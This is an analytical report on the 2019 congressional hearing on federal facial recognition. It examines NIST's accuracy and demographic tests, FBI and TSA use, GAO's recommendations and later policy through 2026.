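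Grother and colleagues detected no false positive differences between groups in one-to-many algorithms from Idemia and a few other developers. One of these algorithms, NEC-3, was on many measures the most accurate they had tested. Gould had told the committee that TSA's pilot used an NEC algorithm, but he did not say which version.

These differences matter less for the FBI's searches. Those searches return candidates even when the person is not in the gallery, so the outcome depends on the reviewer. Grother and colleagues cite evidence that reviewers' accuracy also varies, partly with their own race and sex and those of the people in the photos.

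The algorithm can still affect the order of the list. When their photos were in the gallery, white women were more likely than white men to appear in the top ranks, but this advantage was weaker for Black women. Grother and colleagues suggest that lookalikes may have outscored the right woman and taken first place.

### Did better algorithms reduce the differences?

Romine was right that differences remained, and NIST's results left little doubt that the differences in false positives were significant. His expectation that better algorithms would shrink the differences holds up well for misses, since an algorithm that rarely misses anyone has little room for large gaps between groups, but it is less reliable for false positives. NEC-3 fits the prediction, but the Imperial College algorithm, also among the more accurate, falsely matched American Indian women at least 50 times as often as white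 women.

Grother and colleagues suggest that general progress might not close such gaps, because developers who enter NIST's tests have a strong incentive to lower their overall miss rate, which they can do without equalising false positives.

A vendor could fairly cite the study as proof that software can be highly accurate without measurable differences in false alarms between groups. Buolamwini had asked Congress for a moratorium on police use, partly because misidentification can lead to false arrests. The study supports her concern too, because most of the algorithms showed differences. The vendor's argument applies only to an agency that has chosen one of the better algorithms and checked it. NIST advises agencies to check by testing their own software on their own photos.

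NIST also said it would start reporting results in a way that pushed developers towards roughly equal false positive rates for all groups. Its demographics leaderboard now lets buyers compare algorithms on how much these rates differ between groups, as well as on overall accuracy.

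## What could NIST's tests not settle about federal use?

NIST's tests could measure how often an algorithm made errors and for which groups, but they could not settle whether the FBI or TSA should use it. Several members asked Romine about this. The table pairs five of their questions with his answers from the House Oversight Committee's transcript.

| Member | Question | Romine's answer |
|---|---|---|
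| Paul Gosar | Would he recommend any of the tested algorithms for law enforcement? | NIST does not recommend specific algorithms. |
| Katie Hill | How could TSA best measure the accuracy of its systems? | NIST tests algorithms and is "not expert in testing full systems". |
| Robin Kelly | How would NIST keep any group from suffering lower accuracy? | It can publish the data but has no regulatory authority. |
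| Ayanna Pressley | Had NIST raised red flags about any system a government agency used? | NIST does not interpret its data as red flags and gives everyone the same results. |
| Rashida Tlaib | Is real-time face recognition ready for police? | That is a policy judgment, which NIST is not prepared to make. |

Romine's answer to Gosar needs a qualification, because NIST was already advising the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), TSA's parent department, on algorithms. NIST can advise agencies on their own systems without publicly endorsing any product, and Romine may have had this distinction in mind. No member asked about it, and Romine did not say what NIST had advised.

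Hill asked her question after estimating that, even at 99 percent accuracy, hundreds of the 25,000 passengers who used the Atlanta terminal each week would fail the check. An algorithm's score can't confirm or correct that estimate, because travellers may also fail when the camera takes a poor picture or the gallery lacks a usable photo. Suppose the algorithm recognises 99.7 percent of travellers who have a good photo in the gallery, but 2 percent of all travellers have none. About 570 of the 25,000 would then fail each week, 500 of them because they had no good photo in the gallery, which a NIST test would not show.

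Only TSA and Customs and Border Protection could supply accuracy figures from actual use. Gould called the pilot program's match rate "extremely high" but had no figure with him. Even an exact match rate would not have shown how accurate the system was, because it also counts impostors the system wrongly accepts.

Pressley, a Massachusetts Democrat, had also asked how many government agencies used face recognition. Neither Romine nor Goodwin knew. NIST published warnings about weak algorithms and named their developers, but an agency had to look up its own software and draw the conclusion itself.

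### Tlaib's question and the 2017 video test

Tlaib, a Michigan Democrat who represented part of Detroit, said police there had added face recognition to live cameras at more than 500 locations, including churches, schools and public housing. She told Romine that a March 2017 NIST report had found accuracy as low as 60 percent for real-time use of Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition software.

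She had the date and the number right but the product wrong. *Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) Face Recognition of Non-Cooperative Subjects* (Grother, Quinn and Ngan, 2017) covered 36 prototype algorithms that 16 suppliers had submitted in December 2015, and Amazon was not one of those suppliers. The 60 percent figure matches NIST's announcement that even the more accurate algorithms might identify people from around 60 to more than 99 percent of the time, depending on the footage and the algorithm. The low end may reflect television footage of celebrities, who often had their heads turned. The best algorithm missed 42 percent of them. Romine did not correct the reference to Amazon.

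The test did support Tlaib's doubts about live surveillance. NIST ran the algorithms on 109 hours of recorded video, mostly of people who were not trying to face a camera. In one experiment, ceiling-mounted cameras filmed actors among thousands of passers-by in a transport terminal, and the software had to identify the actors by matching their faces to a gallery of portraits. Grother and colleagues set the threshold high enough to allow only ten false alarms in about 20 hours of video. The best algorithm missed 20 percent of the actors when the gallery held 480 people and 35 percent when it held 48,000. Tlaib put the Detroit database at more than 50 million photos, about a thousand times the size of the 48,000-person gallery.

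When Tlaib asked what the data showed, Romine said that accuracy depended heavily on image quality and injuries, and that blurred or angled faces were much harder to match. He could have said more without making policy. Grother and colleagues had already set technical conditions for using the software on video. High accuracy required one of the few good algorithms, a carefully designed installation, a small and well-kept gallery, and field tests. Watchlist operators had to have people check every candidate match and plan for those people's errors. If a wanted person was very unlikely to pass the camera, that was a reason not to install a system, unless missing the person would be exceptionally harmful. Cummings entered their report into the record that day, but nobody read these conditions to Tlaib.

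Romine also told her he couldn't predict how accurate the systems would become. NIST repeated the test in 2024 with 31 algorithms from 11 developers, again without Amazon. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) compared the lowest miss rates from the two rounds.

| Setting | People in gallery | False alarms allowed | Best in 2015 | Best in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
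| Transport concourse | 48,000 | 10 | 35% | 5% |
| Public space | 4,800 | 10 | 26% | 1% |
| Sports arena | 480 | 200 | 24% | 3% |
| Television journalism | 935 | 100 | 62% | 20% |

These are large gains, although the concourse and arena tests each used only about 50 actors. By then the software could also recognise people at 300 metres, even through turbulent air, but accuracy fell sharply at 650 metres and beyond. The technical case against live use is therefore much weaker than it was when Tlaib asked. Lawmakers still have to decide whether Detroit's police should scan people outside a church or a clinic, and better software makes that decision more urgent.

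### What voluntary testing and a small staff left out

NIST could test only the software that developers chose to submit. Amazon's Rekognition came up repeatedly at the hearing, partly because it had falsely matched 28 members of Congress with mugshots in an experiment by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Gomez, one of the 28, said that the ACLU had used a confidence setting of 80 percent, which he described as Amazon's default. An independent test at several settings would have shown how much that setting contributed to the false matches, but Amazon had submitted nothing to NIST, so NIST had no results.

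Del Greco answered Tlaib's question about a reported FBI pilot of Rekognition by saying the FBI had no contract for it, but this did not help any police force that had bought the product.

The testing programme was also small. Four people worked on face recognition testing, and one more worked full-time on standards for face biometrics. Brenda Lawrence, a Michigan Democrat on the appropriations panel responsible for NIST's budget, asked Romine whether he had enough money. He said he had enough to run the existing programme. She replied that nothing frustrated her more than officials who claimed to have all they needed and later blamed a lack of funds. Romine said that it was awkward for a federal official to discuss funding before Congress, and that "any research organization can do more with more".

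Romine's careful answer left Lawrence with little to act on. She had also asked how much agencies depended on NIST's findings and who else could test new systems. Romine said that agencies' dependence was hard to assess and that he had no information about other testers. Congress could not tell from his testimony whether four people were enough, or who would do the work if they were not.

### How the FBI used NIST's results

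Del Greco drew more from NIST's tests than they could support. She said the tests showed that the FBI's next algorithm was 99.12 percent accurate for the top name on the list and 99.72 percent for a list of 50.

Those figures described software that the FBI was still installing. She quoted 85 percent for the system then in use. At face value, these figures mean that searches for 1,000 people in the database would miss about 150 of them with the old algorithm and about three with the new one, if reviewers checked all 50 candidates. The real improvement may have been smaller, because the 85 percent appears to come from an earlier FBI test on different photos, and Del Greco seemed to tell Jordan that a 2017 retest had put the old algorithm above 90 percent.

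Gomez also asked how the FBI countered people's tendency to trust a computer's results. "Well, through the testing with NIST for sure," Del Greco said, adding that universities and other organisations also supplied test results. That answer was mistaken, because NIST's searches involve no human reviewer and so can't show whether an examiner defers to the machine. A very high score might make the problem worse by giving the examiner more reason to trust the machine.

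Maloney asked about results in the field. Del Greco did not know how many searches had led to arrests or convictions, and confirmed that the FBI had no database tracking whether the searches helped or harmed people. She said she knew of no innocent person arrested because of a search. Without such records, her statement is weak evidence that no such arrests occurred.

### GAO's recommendations

GAO had found many of these gaps in 2016. Of its six recommendations, three concerned privacy and three accuracy. The table shows which of them a laboratory test could have addressed and what eventually satisfied GAO.

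| GAO's recommendation | Could a laboratory test answer it? | What satisfied GAO |
|---|---|---|
| Find out why privacy assessments were late, and fix the process | No | A faster review with a 30-day limit |
| Do the same for public notices about the records | No | The same review, and more notices published |
| Audit whether users follow FBI policy | No | Audits of states and of the FACE Services Unit |
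| Test accuracy at every permitted list size | Yes | A research centre's test in December 2017 |
| Review accuracy in operation every year | Only in part | Repeated searches in 2020 and feedback from users |
| Check whether partners' systems are accurate enough | Only in part | A survey of partner agencies |

By the time of the hearing, GAO had closed only the audit recommendation. The other two privacy recommendations concerned legal duties. A privacy impact assessment explains how an agency collects, stores and shares personal information, and a system of records notice tells the public that a set of records exists. The FBI's mugshot search began in 2011, but the Justice Department did not publish a notice covering its use of face recognition until May 2016. Del Greco said the department disagreed with GAO's reading of the law. Jordan asked Goodwin whether the FBI had met five requirements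 when it set up the system, including timely notice and proper testing, and she answered no to each.

A laboratory could test the effect of list size. The FBI had tested only lists of 50 candidates, although police could ask for as few as two. The December 2017 test found that the system met its required detection rate at every size from two to 50. GAO had also asked for the false positive rate, which the test did not measure. GAO still accepted the test, partly because NIST considered this kind of test suitable where a person reviews every candidate. That is a reasonable way to judge the software, but it means that protecting innocent people depends on the reviewers.

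The evidence on operational accuracy was weaker. The FBI ran the same searches in January and April 2020 and got consistent results. This kind of test can catch faults after an upgrade, but a system that missed the same 15 percent of people both times would also give consistent results. The FBI also reported that no user had raised concerns about accuracy, but users would have trouble noticing a miss because they usually can't tell whether the person they searched for was in the database.

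A NIST score would help assess a partner's system only if the state was running a version NIST had tested, and even then the state's photos and settings could change the result. The FBI sent out a questionnaire instead. Only 13 of the 21 states replied, and their replies did not measure accuracy, although FBI officials said none raised concerns. This was weak support for searching millions of driver's licence photos, especially since Norton had quoted Justice Department officials as seeing value in searching every available external database "regardless of the level of accuracy".

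GAO now lists all six recommendations as implemented. It doesn't say when it closed them, but it cites evidence from July 2020 for two, so it closed those two at least 13 months after the hearing and four years after making them.

### Who was responsible for the judgment?

There is a good case for keeping NIST out of decisions about federal use. Developers take part in its tests voluntarily, and fewer might do so if a poor result could lead NIST to ban their product. Committee members who disagreed about police use could all accept NIST's numbers because it took no side. Error rates also cannot determine how many innocent people police may reasonably investigate to find one suspect, because that depends on the law, the seriousness of the crime and what happens after a match.

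The other witnesses also passed the question on. When Hill asked what rules should stop airlines from misusing passenger data, Goodwin said GAO would not answer that and pointed to its existing recommendations. Gould referred her to Customs and Border Protection for questions about the matching system's privacy. Del Greco told Norton that the field office decided what to do with a lead, and told Massie that prosecutors decided case by case whether the defence learned of other candidates. Each answer was defensible, but together they left nobody responsible for the whole process from photo to arrest.

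That responsibility fell most naturally to the agencies using the technology, since they chose the software, set the rules and could have tracked the outcomes. Congress could have required them to track those outcomes. NIST is less to blame, but Romine could have presented the conditions in its 2017 video report as technical requirements and left members to decide whether to enforce them.

A case from retail shows what an accountable regulator can do. Hom and colleagues cite Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain. The Federal Trade Commission said the chain's system had produced thousands of false matches, and barred it from using facial surveillance for five years. The commission based its case on what had happened in shops, which no test of an algorithm could have shown.

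### What happened after the hearing?

Cummings said he would call the witnesses back in about two months, because he had seen too many officials promise to fix things and never do it. He died in October 2019, and the recall did not happen as he had planned. The committee held its next hearing on the subject on 15 January 2020, under Maloney, and it dealt with commercial use. Romine was the only witness from the June hearing who testified again, according to the transcript, *Facial Recognition Technology (Part III)* (House Committee on Oversight and Reform, 2020).

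Maloney promised legislation "in the very near future", and Jordan said Congress still did not know how and when federal agencies used the technology. Mark Meadows, a North Carolina Republican, argued that the committee was focusing too much on errors. He predicted that false positives would disappear within months, and said he was more worried that the government would identify Gomez correctly and misuse the result. His prediction was far too optimistic, but even perfect accuracy would not prevent that kind of abuse, and this is the main limit of NIST's work.

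In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which required agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it and to monitor it afterwards. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to comply, and their chief AI officers could grant waivers. The memorandum makes the agency that uses a system responsible for testing it, a responsibility the 2019 witnesses had left unclear.

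DHS had already begun the kind of testing Hill asked about. In January 2025 it published performance results for selected uses of face recognition, the most significant of which it had tested at its own Maryland Test Facility, according to HSToday's *Results of 2024 Report on DHS’s Use of Facial Recognition*.

Federal use has spread well beyond the programmes that the committee examined. Immigration and Customs Enforcement, another DHS agency, plans to give potentially more than a thousand agencies an app that checks a person's immigration status from their face, according to *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026). Local officers would use the app, and a wrong match could have serious consequences for the person they scan.

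In September 2026, Congress was still debating the question of authority that Jordan and Meadows had raised in 2019. That month, lawmakers revived a bill that would require explicit congressional authorisation for federal biometric systems (Kimery, 2026, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*).
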